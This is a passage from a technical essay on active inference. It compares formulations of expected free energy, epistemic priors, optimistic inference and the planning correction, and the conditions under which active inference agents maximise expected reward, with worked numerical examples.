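F̄ is lowest for the stuck display, from which the agent learns nothing. J is the same for all four displays. G with preferences over states is higher for noisy displays, but it is equal for a perfect thermometer and a stuck one, since both are perfectly predictable once the state is known. Only the last column ranks the displays by how informative they are.

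In their 2021 paper, Millidge and colleagues traced information-seeking to the entropy of observations, which a divergence objective rewards and an evidence objective doesn't. That entropy has two parts:

H[q(o)] = E H[q(o | s)] + I(o; s)

Rewarding the entropy also rewards the information gain. Rewriting the evidence objective as a divergence requires a term that cancels this entropy reward, and that term discourages information gain.

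The argument explains why evidence objectives contain no drive towards information. It explains less well why divergence objectives do, because the entropy of observations includes noise as well as information, and a divergence over observations rewards both equally. With a flat preference over readings, it gives both the perfect thermometer and the random display a score of zero. Adding the ambiguity to that divergence cancels the reward for noise and leaves the reward for information, which gives the last column of the table. The divergence alone only makes the agent seek varied observations, so the drive towards information in the strict sense comes from the combination.

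By the same algebra, the expected free energy is an upper bound on the divergence over observations only when the observation entropy is at least as large as the information gain. Millidge and colleagues (2021) state this condition in reverse, which contradicts their own equation. For discrete observations and exact posteriors, the correct condition always holds, because the entropy minus the information gain is the ambiguity, which is never negative.

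### Four formulations without an agreed root

The various forms of variational free energy all derive from one definition. Champion and colleagues found no such definition in the literature on expected free energy, and they asked which of its four common formulations could be used to derive the others. They keep the observations the agent predicts strictly separate from those it prefers. Older papers often wrote P(o) for both the preference for an observation and its probability under the agent's model, and then applied Bayes' rule to factors from different distributions.

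With the same likelihood in the forecast and the target, the four formulations line up as follows:

risk over observations + ambiguity
= −(information gain + expected log preference)
≤ risk over states + ambiguity
= −(entropy of states) − E[ln p̃(o, s)]

The last line is the definition given at the start of this section. The first equality follows from splitting the observation entropy as above. The inequality holds because the risk over states equals the risk over observations plus E KL[q(s | o) ‖ p̃(s | o)], which can't be negative.

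A modeller who starts from the risk over states can derive the last formulation but not the first two, which are only lower bounds. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston justifies this starting point by beginning with an agent that reaches its preferred states. Champion and colleagues start from the risk over observations instead and obtain all four formulations, two of them only as upper bounds. Nobody has yet justified that starting point from first principles.

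Minimising the upper bound does not always minimise the quantity below it, although Champion and colleagues say that it will. In the earlier example of the thermometer that sticks in the cold, a room that is warm 80 per cent of the time gives warm readings 82 per cent of the time, so the matching preference over readings is (0.82, 0.18). The upper bound, risk over states plus ambiguity, was lowest with the room warm 85 per cent of the time. The lower quantity, risk over observations plus ambiguity, is 0.399 at 80 per cent, 0.382 at 85 and 0.350 at 100, so an agent that minimises it never lets the room get cold. This example shows that the two versions can produce different behaviour, which Champion and colleagues leave open.

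They also found that some preferences over observations don't correspond to any preference over states. In their example, two states each produce their own observation 60 per cent of the time and the other one 40 per cent of the time, and the agent prefers to see the two observations 80 and 20 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred states gives 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. In the room example, even a permanently warm room gives warm readings only 60 per cent of the time, so no way of heating it can produce 80 per cent. Only preferences for between 40 and 60 per cent warm readings correspond to a preference over states.

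An agent that wants 80 per cent warm readings can still compare its plans, and it will keep the room warm because that gets closest to its target. But a modeller who states preferences over observations can't assume that the form with preferences over states describes the same agent. Preferences over states are always valid, but they can be hard to write down when a neural network has learned the states and nobody knows what they mean.

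### Scoring plans and then inferring

Active inference uses both G and variational free energy. The agent first computes G for each available plan u and assigns each plan a prior probability proportional to exp(−G(u)). It then minimises variational free energy with respect to its beliefs about states and plans, given that prior and the observations so far. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) gives this as the standard account, in which planning comes from a prior over paths that favours low expected free energy. If the only available plans were the two in the earlier table that keep the room warm 85 and 100 per cent of the time, their G scores of 0.389 and 0.548 would give them prior probabilities of 54 and 46 per cent.

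Hafner and colleagues raise two practical objections to expected free energy. First, its information gain term influences only the choice of action, so the agent's representations never change to support better exploration. Second, typical implementations score every plan separately, which becomes impractical for long plans. With four actions, there are 256 four-step plans but about a trillion twenty-step plans. Minimising the joint divergence instead adjusts representations and actions in a single optimisation.

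Whether the two steps amount to one objective depends partly on how they are described. All the agent's inferences minimise variational free energy, but G enters as a prior, and minimising free energy does not determine which prior to use. If we replaced G with minus the expected reward, the agent would still minimise variational free energy, but it would favour plans for their reward. The claim to a single objective therefore needs an independent reason for the prior to contain G.

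*Active inference and artificial reasoning* takes the form of G from a version of the free energy principle that describes the paths of physical systems. Friston, Da Costa and co-authors published that derivation in 2023, and Champion and colleagues examine it. Under the derivation, the formulations are equal when random fluctuations are vanishingly small and observations lose almost no information about states. But the ambiguity term also vanishes under those conditions. Friston and co-authors call the term redundant for such systems and keep it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous states. That is a reasonable design choice, but the derivation doesn't supply the term that separates G from J.

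Another route is to change the free energy itself. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2018) compares the usual scheme, which takes observations as given, with a *generalised free energy* that also covers beliefs about observations. Later researchers built on this by subtracting a mutual information term from the free energy, only in the part of the model that concerns the future. The agent then has one procedure, with different formulas before and after the present.

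### Epistemic priors

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) keeps the ordinary formula throughout and instead multiplies the model by extra factors called *epistemic priors*. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) credits the idea to earlier work by de Vries and co-authors. The version without unknown parameters is short enough to derive here.

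Let p(o, s, u) be the agent's model of what plans lead to, and p̃(s) its preferences. Add one factor for plans and one for states:

e(u) = exp(H[q(s | u)])

e(s) = exp(−H[q(o | s)])

The free energy of the enlarged model is

F = E[ln q(o, s, u) − ln p(o, s, u) − ln p̃(s) − ln e(u) − ln e(s)]

On average, −ln e(u) equals ln q(s | u), and −ln e(s) equals the ambiguity. Put these together with −ln p̃(s) and the result is the risk plus the ambiguity of each plan, so

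F = E[G(u)] + KL[q(o, s, u) ‖ p(o, s, u)]

The last term, the complexity, penalises beliefs that depart from the model. The factor for plans is necessary because ln q(s | u) appears only once in F but must appear in both the risk and the complexity. The full version has a third factor, which favours observations that change the agent's beliefs about its parameters.

The algebra is right, but it restates G more than it explains it. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that the priors don't encode intuitive preferences, and that they constructed them to make the free energy decompose in this way. In their proof, they write out G, collect the leftover terms, and choose priors that cancel them. The same method would work for any cost c(u), with exp(−c(u)) as the prior. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) applies the method to a model with more unknown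 parameters, and has to add a prior for every factor that the preferences don't already cover. If the priors came from an independent principle, one would expect that principle to determine them before anyone had written out G.

These priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the belief that the agent is trying to find. Nuijten and colleagues describe the result as a fixed-point problem and report that standard optimisers converged on a fixed point in all their tests. They define the priors only up to a normalising factor, which they treat as a constant. But making e(u) sum to 1 requires dividing it by the sum of exp(H[q(s | u)]) over all plans, and this sum changes with q. The proposition's decomposition is therefore exact only for unnormalised weights. The same limitation applied to expected reward when it was written as a "target" that changed with the policy.

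F also does not require q to be an accurate forecast. Suppose a single plan will make the room warm half the time, with a target of 80 per cent and a thermometer that is right 90 per cent of the time in both states. The beliefs that minimise F are a compromise between prediction and preference. They give warm and cold weights of √(0.5 × 0.8) and √(0.5 × 0.2), so the agent expects warmth two times in three. The forecast of the readings is worse. The ambiguity and complexity sum to −E[ln p(o | s)], which is lowest when the agent is certain of the most likely reading in each state, so it expects the thermometer never to be wrong. The G inside F therefore scores an optimistic forecast, whereas the usual scheme scores the forecast that the model actually makes.

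The construction still lets engineers apply general-purpose inference methods to a problem that used to need special search procedures. A full table of beliefs for a maze with five locations and four steps takes 180,256 numbers, but if the beliefs factor step by step, the count grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The construction also isolates the terms that ordinary inference lacks, so researchers can remove them and see what changes. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, rewrites the priors as explicit entropy corrections and finds that they aren't sufficient for proper planning, which needs a separate correction.

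## Why inferring a good future is not yet planning

Epistemic priors turned out to lack a correction for an older problem with choosing actions by inference. If an agent assumes that the future will go well and then infers what it must have done, it may infer that luck was part of the reason. This error is called *optimistic inference*.

### Believing in luck

A risky action wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins nothing, while a safe action always pays 2. The risky action has an expected reward of 1, so a reward maximiser plays safe. Control as inference instead weights each outcome by its probability times exp(reward). If both actions are equally likely beforehand, their total weights are

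risky: 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 2,203.5

safe: e² = 7.4

The posterior therefore gives the risky action a probability of 99.7 per cent. It also gives winning after that action a probability of 99.96 per cent, though the true chance is 10 per cent.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the agent in effect assumes it has some control over chance, with a penalty for departing from the true odds. In the gamble, raising the assumed chance of winning from 0.1 to nearly 1 adds a divergence penalty of about ln 10 = 2.3 and gains almost 10 in reward, so the risky action scores 7.7, against 2 for the safe one. The problem disappears in a deterministic world, where there is no luck to assume.

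The exponential weights make the error much worse. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies agents that imitate the actions from their own successful attempts, and defines success so that its probability is proportional to the reward. In the gamble, success has a probability of 0.1 after the risky action and 0.2 after the safe one. Conditioning on success lowers the risky action's probability to one third and raises the expected reward from 1.5 to 1.67. Russo proves that this update never makes the policy worse. In a one-step problem, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean, here (0.05 / 0.15)² ≈ 11 per cent.

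The update is safe but conservative, and it depends on how success is defined. If success means winning more than 5, only the risky action can succeed, so the agent always chooses it. Russo warns that high thresholds can favour volatile actions. Successful attempts also reflect what Russo calls "lucky draws" as well as good choices, and an imitator can copy only the choices.

### Holding the odds fixed

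Levine's remedy is the assumption mentioned earlier with control as inference, that the agent can't revise the odds. Write u for the action, s for its outcome and p(s | u) for the true odds. With a uniform prior over actions, the free energy is, up to a constant,

F = E[ln q(u) + ln q(s | u) − ln p(s | u) − r(s)]

where the average is over the agent's beliefs q. Setting q(s | u) equal to p(s | u) cancels the two middle terms:

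F = −E[r(s)] − H[q(u)]

This is the maximum-entropy objective again. The agent now chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so the odds of gambling are e¹ to e², or a 27 per cent chance. It no longer assumes that it will be lucky, but it still chooses partly at random.

Optimism and randomness thus have separate causes. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) controls randomness with an inverse temperature for the agent's choices and optimism with another for the environment's. A positive value for the environment makes the agent treat the environment's move as its own, which produces risk-seeking. The model reduces to maximising expected utility as the agent's parameter goes to infinity and the environment's goes to zero.

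### The planning correction

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, remove the randomness by adding the entropy of the policy to the free energy. For one step, H[q(u)] = −E[ln q(u)], so

F + H[q(u)] = E[ln q(s | u) − ln p(s | u)] − E[r(s)]

= E KL[q(s | u) ‖ p(s | u)] − E[r(s)]

If the agent's beliefs about outcomes match the true odds, the divergence is zero and only the expected reward remains. When there are several steps, the correction adds the conditional entropy H(u_t | s_{t−1}) at each step, which is the average uncertainty about the action once the state is known. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derive this correction by putting an unknown policy into the model and maximising over that policy. The best policy equals the agent's belief about its actions, so the two logarithms cancel.

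The condition about accurate beliefs matters. If the agent may still choose q(s | u), the best belief for each action leaves a score of ln E[exp(r(s))], with the average under the true odds. That is 7.7 for the risky action and 2 for the safe one, as before. The table gives the chance of gambling under each combination:

| Objective | Agent may revise the odds | Odds held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 99.7% | 27% |
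| Free energy plus policy entropy | 100% | 0% |

Only the combination of both remedies maximises expected reward. Used alone, the planning correction makes the agent gamble every time.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues are explicit that their general objective is an exponential utility. They multiply the reward by a parameter, here β, and divide the whole objective by it. To be maximised, this gives

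E[r(s)] − (1/β) E KL[q(s | u) ‖ p(s | u)]

As β approaches zero, any departure from the true odds becomes infinitely expensive, so the agent maximises expected reward. In the gamble it switches to the safe action when β falls below about 0.15. Without the planning correction, lowering β can't solve the problem, because it also makes the actions more random. Plain inference never chooses the safe action more than about 51 per cent of the time, whatever the value of β. (With the odds fixed and no correction, reward maximisation appears at the other extreme, as β grows.)

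Later descriptions are less careful. In their paper on epistemic priors, Nuijten and colleagues say that the correction essentially turns inference into maximising expected reward. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* says much the same, and its main formula treats every term except the expected reward as constant. But one of those terms is the divergence between the odds the agent believes and the true odds, which is constant only if the agent can't revise its beliefs. The mistake is harmless when there are only two possible rewards, such as one for success and one for failure, because the exponential score then rises with the probability of success and so ranks actions correctly.

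The correction does fix a different error, in how plain inference treats the agent's own later choices. Suppose a left corridor leads to a room with two buttons worth 2 each, and a right corridor leads to a room with buttons worth 2.5 and 0. Nothing in the environment is random. Plain inference scores each room as if the agent might press any button there. It adds up the buttons' weights, which gives 2e² = 14.8 for the left and e^2.5 + 1 = 13.2 for the right, so the agent goes left 53 per cent of the time. With the correction, the agent counts only the best button in each room and goes right.

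### Theorem 1

Planning with expected free energy needs further terms. Theorem 1 of *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* rewrites the epistemic priors of the previous section as entropies. Let o be an observation and θ the unknown parameters of the model, and let F now include preferences over states and observations. The free energy with all three epistemic priors is then

F + Σ [2 H(o_t | s_t, θ) − H(s_t | s_{t−1}, u_t) − H(o_t | s_t)]

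where the sum runs over future steps and every entropy is taken under q.

The proof takes the priors one at a time. Free energy subtracts the average logarithm of each factor in the model. The prior on actions contributes −H(s_t | s_{t−1}, u_t), and the prior on states contributes H(o_t | s_t, θ). The prior on observations is the exponential of how far an observation moves the belief about θ. Its average logarithm is the information gain about θ:

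H(o_t | s_t) − H(o_t | s_t, θ)

Subtracting this gives the remaining terms, including the second copy of H(o_t | s_t, θ). The result contains no priors, so the earlier problem with their normalising factors does not arise.

Each entropy has its own effect on behaviour:

- **Transition entropy**, H(s_t | s_{t−1}, u_t), has a minus sign, so the agent favours actions whose outcomes vary. This changes the goal from maximising expected log preference to matching a distribution.
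- **Sensor noise**, H(o_t | s_t, θ), is the uncertainty about an observation when the agent knows both the state and the parameters. One copy of it penalises ambiguity.
- **Observation entropy**, H(o_t | s_t), also includes uncertainty about the parameters. Subtracting it and adding the second copy of sensor noise rewards learning about θ, which active inference calls *novelty*.

A thermometer with uncertain wiring shows how the last two combine. It is right 90 per cent of the time if wired correctly and wrong 90 per cent of the time if wired backwards, and the agent thinks each equally likely. In a room known to be warm, the sensor noise is 0.325 and the observation entropy is 0.693. The total is 2 × 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.043, so reading the thermometer is slightly worthwhile. Once the agent knows the wiring, both entropies are 0.325 and the total is +0.325. The noise still counts against reading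 the thermometer, but nothing offsets it because the agent has nothing left to learn about the wiring, θ.

### From plain inference to expected free energy

Nuijten and colleagues arrange the objectives in order of the entropies they add to F. The table below gives the multiplier for each entropy, and its last row adds the case of Theorem 1 without the planning correction:

| Objective | Policy entropy | Transition entropy | Sensor noise | Observation entropy |
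|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy planning | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-minimising planning | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning with expected free energy | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Theorem 1 alone | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

If the forecasts are accurate, cross-entropy planning minimises the cross-entropy between predicted and preferred states. When the preferences come from a reward by the exponential rule, this is the same as maximising expected reward. Risk-minimising planning replaces the cross-entropy with a divergence, and the full objective adds terms for ambiguity and novelty. Theorem 1 alone has the right terms for active inference but still rewards the agent for acting at random.

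The divergence in the third row differs from the joint divergence in one respect, which is that it doesn't count the variety in outcomes that comes from varying the actions. Suppose the target is a warm room 80 per cent of the time, and the room is certain to be warm with the heater on and cold with it off. Risk-minimising planning scores the two actions separately, at −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for on and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 for off, so it leaves the heater on. An agent minimising the joint divergence over room states could run the heater 80 per cent of the time and bring its score to zero. A risk-minimising agent matches the spread of outcomes in a target only as far as the environment itself is random.

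All of these methods start from the same free energy, and Nuijten and colleagues say that only the choice of entropy corrections is specific to active inference. More precisely, then, the earlier objection to the single-objective claim is that reward maximisation and active inference differ by the last three entropies in the table, and minimising free energy gives no reason to add them.

The additional terms also make the problem harder to solve. For an ordinary MDP, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' objective is concave, so a search can't get stuck on a false peak, and it becomes a linear program as β approaches zero. To handle the full set of entropies, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* replaces each one with a smaller optimisation:

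H(o | s) = min over c of E[−ln c(o | s)]

The auxiliary distribution c is best when it equals q(o | s). When an entropy has a plus sign, c and q both minimise the objective, but when it has a minus sign, c has to maximise what q minimises. The usual convergence guarantees for this kind of message-passing algorithm don't cover min-max problems. Nuijten and colleagues therefore move c only part of the way at each update and tune the step size for each environment. Their runs typically converged within 150 iterations, but they have no proof of convergence in general.

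### Plans that respond to later observations

The choice of policy entropy also determines whether the agent can plan to react to what it will observe. Suppose a short route ends in two passages, one of which is blocked, and the agent will see which one when it arrives. Getting through earns 1, failing earns 0, and a longer route earns 0.6 for certain. The fixed plans "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" are each worth 0.5, so an agent comparing fixed plans takes the long route. An agent that can plan to "enter, then take whichever passage is open" values the short route at 1. Replanning after each observation doesn't help the first agent, because it never takes the short route.

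Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that inference for the best fixed plan adds H(u_t) to the free energy instead of H(u_t | s_{t−1}). These terms differ by the mutual information between action and state, so the first version penalises the agent for reacting to the state. In a deterministic world, a fixed plan does as well as one that reacts to the state. On 5,000 small random problems, their approximate planning method gave the best results when the dynamics were very noisy, while exact inference over fixed plans did better when there was little noise.

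Standard expected free energy also scores fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated inference*, a later version of active inference, searches a tree of possible observations and chooses an action for each branch. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) asked whether the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from the tree search or from letting later actions depend on later states.

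The test was a maze with two possible goals. If the agent keeps its movements reliable, it earns 1 for reaching the right goal and −1 for ending anywhere else on the ring of locations. If it makes them unreliable, it falls into a safe sink worth 0.33. A cue reveals the right goal, but the agent then lands at a random location and must adapt its next move. Each method had 100 runs.

| Method | Mean reward | Reached the right goal | Visited the cue |
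|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Planning correction only | −0.12 | 44% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors | 0.967 | 98% | 100% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | −0.06 | 1% | 100% |
| Standard expected free energy | 0.065 | 12% | 55% |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.927 | 95% | 100% |

The fourth row isolates the effect of reacting. The agent in that row always visits the cue, but it can't plan to use what it will learn there, so it almost never reaches the right goal. The epistemic priors involve no tree search, yet they do about as well as sophisticated inference. This is good evidence that reacting matters more than the search procedure, at least in a maze this small.

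The second row is harder to reconcile with the usual description of the planning correction. Nuijten and de Vries say that this objective addresses optimistic inference and produces correct goal-directed behaviour. But guessing between the goals has an expected reward of zero, so an agent that ignored the cue and maximised expected reward would take the sink's 0.33 instead. The exponential score could explain the guessing, because with β = 1 a guess scores ln(0.5 × e + 0.5 × e⁻¹) = 0.434, which is more than 0.33. The beliefs in this experiment also let later actions depend on the hidden goal, which may make guessing look better than it is.

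The successful agent with epistemic priors didn't use the planning correction, but it always took the most probable first action, which removes much of the randomness the correction is meant to remove. In the experiments of *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, the only method without the planning correction also lacks the epistemic terms. So neither paper tests what the correction adds once the epistemic terms are present, and the argument that an agent needs both rests on the derivation.

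## When active inference maximises expected reward

An agent that scores plans by expected free energy takes account of risk, ambiguity and sometimes novelty. A reward maximiser looks only at expected reward, yet the two sometimes choose the same actions. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between dynamic programming and active inference*, worked out when this happens. (The 2023 version has the title *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*.) Their theorems assume that:

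- there are finitely many states, actions and time steps;
- the agent knows how its actions change the state;
- its beliefs about the state are the exact Bayesian ones;
- its target over states is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward, and β grows without limit.

The last assumption is the *zero-temperature limit*, since β is an inverse temperature.

### Why the entropy drops out

Suppose the agent can see the state, so there is no ambiguity. Write s for the whole path of future states and u for a fixed sequence of actions. The expected free energy is then the risk alone:

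G(u) = KL[q(s | u) ‖ p̃(s)] = ln Z − β E[R(s)] − H[q(s | u)]

Compare u with another sequence, v, whose expected reward is lower by Δ:

G(v) − G(u) = βΔ + H[q(s | u)] − H[q(s | v)]

With n states and T steps there are at most nᵀ paths, so each entropy lies between 0 and T ln n. A sequence whose expected reward is lower by Δ can therefore have the lower G only if βΔ is at most T ln n. Because there are finitely many sequences, the gap between the best expected reward and the next best is positive. Once β exceeds T ln n divided by that gap, which is finite for any one problem, the sequence with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. This is Lemma 14 of Da Costa and colleagues, with an explicit threshold for β.

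Entropy still decides between sequences with equal expected reward. If one action earns 0.5 for certain and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent chooses the second, however large β is. The entropy is that of the states once the actions are fixed, so a trapdoor that opens at random adds to it, but having ten doors to choose between does not. Da Costa and colleagues describe the agent's preference as keeping options open, which is misleading because the entropy measures how random the outcomes are, not how many options the agent has.

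The agent must also compare its plans at a finite β before β grows. If β were infinite from the start, the target would give zero probability to every state except those with the highest reward. In many problems, every plan would then have infinite divergence, so the agent could not rank them.

### One step ahead and no further

The standard scheme weights each action sequence by exp(−G), adds up the weights of the sequences that start with the same action, takes the first action with the highest total and then plans again. When only one step remains, each sequence is a single action, so Lemma 14 applies and the scheme maximises expected reward in the limit (Theorem 15).

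With two steps, active inference can fail to maximise expected reward. Suppose action L leads to one of two rooms with equal chance. In the first room the agent must press a red button to earn 1, and in the second a blue one. The wrong button earns nothing. Action R leads to a third room, where either button earns 0.7. The agent will see which room it is in before it presses a button.

*Backward induction* solves such problems by starting from the last decision. In each room behind L, the best button earns 1, and in the room behind R it earns 0.7. One step earlier, L is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and R is worth 0.7, so the agent should choose L.

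The standard scheme compares fixed sequences instead. "L, then red" and "L, then blue" each earn 1 half the time, so each has an expected reward of 0.5. Both sequences that start with R earn 0.7. In the limit the agent therefore chooses R and earns 0.3 less than it could, just as the agent with fixed plans avoided the short route with the blocked passage.

Da Costa and colleagues attribute the failure to summing over action sequences, because the totals include sequences that the agent would never go on to follow. That can matter at a finite β, but as β goes to infinity, the sequence with the highest expected reward dominates every total. The remaining cause is that each sequence is fixed in advance. This loses no reward in a deterministic world, so the standard scheme maximises reward there over any number of steps. In general, the theorem guarantees this only for a single step.

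### Scoring plans recursively

Sophisticated inference avoids this failure by choosing a later action for each possible outcome. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, call an agent *sophisticated* when it has beliefs about its own later beliefs. With visible states, the score of an action a in state s is

G(a | s) = KL[q(s′ | s, a) ‖ p̃(s′)] + E[min over a′ of G(a′ | s′)]

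where s′ is the next state. The first term is the risk of the next step, and the second is the average score of the best action in whichever state follows. At the last step there is only the first term.

In the example, the agent first scores the buttons. The scores here omit the constant ln Z, which is the same for every plan. The correct button behind L gets −β, the wrong one gets 0, and each button behind R gets −0.7β. The agent then gives L −ln 2 for its risk, because L leads to either of two rooms, plus −β for what follows. The table reverses the signs, so higher is better there.

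| β | Fixed sequences: L | Fixed sequences: R | Recursive: L | Recursive: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 0.70 |
| 3.47 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 4.16 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 7.00 | 10.69 | 7.00 |

The recursive agent chooses L at every β. The standard agent chooses L only when β is below 3.47, and only because L's unpredictable outcome gives it a bonus of ln 2. After choosing L, it sees which room it is in, presses the correct button and earns 1. Above 3.47, the bonus is no longer enough to make it choose L, and its reward falls to 0.7. So in this example, moving towards the limit makes the standard agent worse at earning reward.

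(Many implementations add up a separate divergence for each time step, as if the steps were independent. That counts the uncertainty about the room again when it reappears as uncertainty about the outcome. The standard agent's bonus for L doubles and it switches at β = 6.93, but the limit is the same.)

Theorem 16 states that the recursive scheme coincides with backward induction in the limit. The proof goes backwards through the steps. At the last one, the agent maximises expected reward by the one-step result. Now suppose it acts optimally from some step onwards. The score of an action one step earlier is then −β times the expected reward from taking it and continuing optimally, minus an entropy of at most T ln n, plus a constant. As β grows, the reward term decides, so the agent acts optimally at the earlier step as well. (One line of the published proof has the wrong sign on the entropy,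 but the conclusion stands.)

With nine states, four actions and ten steps, a recursive forward search could meet up to 36¹⁰ branches, about 3.7 million billion. Friston and colleagues save time by ignoring branches with a low predicted probability, but the guarantee no longer holds if one of those branches contains something important. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) replaces the forward search with dynamic programming, which works backwards and reuses its results. When the states are visible, this needs only 10 × 9 × 4 = 360 scores.

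### Hidden states

When the agent can't see the state, G also includes the ambiguity. With m possible observations, ambiguity is at most ln m per step and doesn't grow with β. By the same argument as for Lemma 14, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy therefore has the highest expected reward in the limit (Proposition 18). Among equally rewarding sequences, the agent picks the one that maximises the entropy of states minus the ambiguity.

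Proposition 18 concerns fixed sequences, so by itself it doesn't produce an agent that uses what it observes. Da Costa and colleagues then state, without a separate proof, that the recursive scheme also maximises reward here. The proof would be short, since the recursion now runs over beliefs instead of states and each step still adds only a limited amount of entropy and ambiguity.

For example, suppose the two rooms behind L look alike, but each has a sign that names the right button with probability p. An agent that plans to follow the sign values L at p. Its score for L, with the sign reversed as before, has two parts:

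- first step: ln 2 for the entropy of the room, minus H(p) for the ambiguity of the sign;
- second step: βp for the reward, plus H(p) for the entropy of the outcome.

Here H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The total for L is βp + ln 2, and the total for R is 0.7β. If the sign is right 90 per cent of the time, L earns more and the agent chooses it at every β. If the sign is right 60 per cent of the time, R earns more, but the agent still chooses L until β passes 6.93.

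Friston and colleagues introduce sophisticated inference with a similar game. It has three arms. One outer arm wins and the other loses, and the middle arm has no payoff but reveals which is which. The player can't switch after choosing an outer arm. They say the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but this is true only of sequences fixed in advance. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, "middle, then left" has an expected payoff of 0, but "middle, then whichever arm wins" has a payoff of 1. A reward maximiser that can plan to react to what it learns therefore also starts in the middle. The game contrasts planning a fixed sequence with planning to react, and an agent can plan either way under active inference or reward maximisation.

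### How much reward is lost at a finite β

The theorems apply to any objective of the form β times expected reward plus a bounded term, so they show little that is specific to active inference. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and KL control have objectives of this form and the same limit. Each becomes reward maximisation when its target is so sharp that it no longer rewards spread. It is therefore more useful to know how far behaviour departs from reward maximisation before the limit, as it did in the earlier choice between a sure reward and a gamble.

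For the recursive scheme there is a simple bound. With known dynamics and visible states, the entropy of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent is therefore doing backward induction on an altered reward, R plus 1/β times that entropy. Let π be the policy it chooses and π* the one with the highest expected reward. Since π does at least as well on the altered reward,

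E[R under π] + H(π)/β ≥ E[R under π*] + H(π*)/β

where H(π) is the expected total of the entropies along the path. Each total is between 0 and T ln n, so the lost reward is at most T ln n / β, or ln n / β per step. With hidden states, the same argument gives T(ln n + ln m)/β.

The bound can't be improved much. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, construct a problem with J + 2 states and two actions in which one branch is worse by Δ at every step after the first. An active inference agent prefers the worse branch whenever βΔ is below ln J, the entropy of a uniform distribution over J states. Its loss per step can therefore come close to ln J / β, while the bound is ln(J + 2) / β. With J = 10 and Δ = 0.1, β has to exceed 23 before the agent chooses the better branch. The agent already knows the dynamics and the rewards, so more experience won't correct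 this mistake.

Some agents also choose actions at random, with each action's probability depending on its score. In the two-room example at β = 10, a recursive agent that gives actions probabilities proportional to exp(−G) would still choose R about 2.4 per cent of the time. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that choosing this way leaves every action with some minimum probability, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by having the agent always take a best-scoring action.

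That removes a second temperature, 1/β, which sets how much entropy and information count within G. The first temperature sets how reliably the agent picks the plan with the lowest G. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, send only the first to zero. They study agents that can give up some reward to make observations before committing to an answer. They show that minimising recursive expected free energy is the same as maximising reward plus information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 on information gain when it is measured in *nats*, the unit that comes with natural logarithms. They argue that the theory fixes this weight, so it doesn't need tuning.

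But the weight is fixed only relative to the units of reward, so choosing those units is a way of choosing β. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and both answers are equally likely to be correct. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time is available, but taking it reduces the reward by 0.7. Testing raises the expected payoff of the answer from 0 to 0.6, so it loses 0.1 overall. It also yields 0.193 nats of information, so an agent with a weight of 1 takes the test. Doubling every gain and loss only changes the units, but testing then loses 0.2, which is more than the 0.193 it gains in information, so the same agent declines the test.

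Cooper and Velasquez's experiments fit this reading. A weight of 1 earned the most reward in two of their five test environments, and a weight of 0.5 did in the other three. They acknowledge that a weight of 1 makes the agent explore too much in the simplest environment, where the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a correct one.

### Learned dynamics and inexact beliefs

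Taking the limit can do harm if the agent has to learn how its actions change the world. Consider an agent that plans with its current best estimate of the dynamics, plus a bonus for novelty, meaning information about the parameters. As the agent repeats an action, the novelty shrinks in proportion to the number of tries, faster than the error in the estimate, which shrinks with the square root of that number. If the action has two equally likely outcomes, then after 100 tries the typical error in their estimated probabilities is 0.05 and the novelty of another try is below 0.01 nats. After 10,000 tries, the error is 0.005 and the novelty is below 0.0001 nats.

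The bonus soon becomes too small to make up for a run of bad luck. In a problem with four states and two actions, Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, for any fixed β, such an agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the better action. As β grows, the bonus disappears, and nothing in the objective encourages the agent to check its estimate.

The remedy is to use the square root of the novelty, multiplied by the range of values at stake and a logarithmic factor. If the agent's description of the states is accurate, the total loss then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The correction amounts to giving ordinary novelty a weight that grows with experience, so no constant weight on information relative to reward would work. The remedy also drops the entropy of states from the objective. For a fixed reward, the guarantee is no better than that of a standard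 reinforcement learning method that adds a bonus for uncertainty about value.

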